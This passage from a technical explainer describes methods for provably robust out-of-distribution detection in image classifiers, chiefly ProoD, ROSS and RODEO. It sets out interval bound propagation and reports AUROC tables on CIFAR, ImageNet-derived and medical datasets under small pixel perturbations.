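A limit on the discriminator's output therefore limits the combined confidence, no matter how badly an altered image misleads the classifier. If no allowed change can raise the discriminator's output above 30%, the combined confidence in a ten-class problem can't exceed 37%.

Meinke and colleagues calculate the limit with interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest values each unit could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Its highest value is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, and its lowest is 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a limit on the final output.

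The researchers train the discriminator with binary cross-entropy, except that the loss for each outlier uses the highest output the calculation allows. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with Outlier Exposure on the combined output. Before this second stage, they add a constant to the discriminator's logit, because training it to give outliers low probabilities also makes it give familiar images low probabilities.

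In the table, the guaranteed AUROC is a proven lower bound on the AUROC when each pixel value in every outlier may change by up to 0.01. The last three columns show results for ProoD and for its discriminator alone. The animal photographs come from nine broad ImageNet classes.

| Familiar data | Test outliers | Outlier Exposure, unaltered | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
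|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.3% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 58.2% |
| Animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 57.5% | 76.8% |
| Animals | Aircraft | 99.7% | 99.8% | 67.4% | 89.3% |

ProoD is almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier. It classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.01% for the ordinary classifier, and 77.16% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 77.38%. An earlier method from the same group applied such limits to the whole classifier. It was about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10 when the researchers retrained it, and less than 25% accurate on CIFAR-100.

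ProoD's guarantees are modest. Three of the six are below 50%, the AUROC that a detector giving random scores would keep however the images were altered. Outlier Exposure has no guarantee, though, and actual alterations lowered its AUROC to below 1% on every test in the table.

At a practical threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ProoD could not guarantee to reject more than about 0.1% of the altered outliers in any of these tests. One reason is probably the constant added to the discriminator's logit. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which raises a proven upper limit of 50% on the discriminator's output to 95%, and the limit on the combined confidence from 55% to 96%. Without the constant, the guarantees would be stronger, but ProoD might detect unaltered outliers less well.

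### Why separate networks help here

Shared training gave better average detection in earlier comparisons, but the calculated limits for a provable discriminator get looser with every layer. If two units both compute the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval bound propagation gives a range of −1 to 1. In a deep network, this looseness accumulates until the limits are useless.

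Meinke and colleagues therefore use only five main layers for the discriminator, while the classifier has 18 or 50. The two also need different training. On the CIFAR datasets, the discriminator was trained for 1,000 passes through the data and the classifier for 100. During the discriminator's training, the allowed change to the inputs grew slowly at first. A shared network would have to compromise on both depth and training.

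The shallow discriminator is a poor detector on its own, with an AUROC of 62.9% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data. This does little harm because the classifier, trained on the same outliers, detects unaltered ones well. The discriminator matters mainly when an altered image has made the classifier confident. The researchers tried ten discriminator designs and found no relationship between size and performance.

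Keeping the discriminator separate also lets a team add it to an existing classifier. The combined formula never changes the top-ranked class, so accuracy stays the same. With an existing Outlier Exposure classifier, the guaranteed AUROC was 44.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 50.1% for animals against flowers. These figures are slightly to moderately lower than with a classifier trained around the discriminator.

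### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests confirm that ordinary uncertainty scores give almost no protection. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, altered outliers so that CIFAR-10 classifiers would score them as familiar. The table gives AUROC averaged over six test sets, at three limits on how much each pixel value could change.

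| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy score | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| Maximum softmax probability with ROSS | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |

ROSS, their defence, needs no retraining. It makes 25 copies of an input, adds random noise to each and takes the median score. If the median is already high, the input gets a bonus, which is larger when the 25 scores are close together. The idea is that small changes affect scores less for familiar images than for outliers. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same difference but scores an input by the lowest score found among slightly changed versions of it. Stoica and colleagues found that this method defended better against changes that made familiar images look strange than against disguised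 outliers.

The noise in ROSS also makes detection worse on unaltered images. With GEN, a score related to entropy, a low noise level gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images and 18.9% on outliers altered by up to 8/255. The level that Stoica and colleagues chose gave 84.7% and 54.3%. Still more noise gave 58.8% and 50.5%, so the detector was not much better than guessing in either case.

Most of these tests aimed the changes at the underlying score rather than at ROSS as a whole. In a smaller test, changes aimed at ROSS itself did less damage, but there is no proof that ROSS withstands such changes, so a better search for them might still defeat it.

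Mirzaei and colleagues' method, RODEO, instead adds an outlier class to the classifier and trains it on familiar images and outliers that have been altered to mislead it as much as possible. When only one class is familiar, this is an ordinary discriminator trained on harder examples. RODEO's average AUROC over the 11 datasets was 83.7% on unaltered images and 63.5% on altered ones. Several ordinary detectors did better on unaltered images, but the best of them fell from 90.1% on those to 3.7% on altered ones.

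The choice of training outliers mattered even more than in ordinary detection. RODEO creates outliers by using an image generator to turn familiar images into related but different ones, such as a screw into a nail or a broken screw. Mirzaei and colleagues compared these images with other outliers on six datasets, using the same training method.

| Training outliers | Unaltered images | Altered images |
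|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 54.8% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| RODEO's generated images | 85.1% | 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, training with ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as training with the generated images, scoring 69.3% against 70.2% on altered images. On head scans, the photographs gave only 1.3%, compared with 68.6% for the generated images. A network probably learns little from photographs of everyday objects about what lies close to a medical scan. Even RODEO scored only 14.9% on altered images of factory products.

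Standard benchmarks don't reveal these failures. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, point out that OpenOOD leaves out deliberately altered images. They also distinguish changes that disguise an outlier from changes that make a classifier mislabel a familiar image. They examined 16 detectors for the second kind of change and rated only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, as even partly robust.

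ProoD doesn't address that second problem, because its guarantee covers only altered outliers. Someone could still change a photograph of a dog so that the classifier labels it a truck or the detector flags it as an outlier. The guarantee also assumes that no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, and the bounds for other kinds of change would have to be calculated differently.
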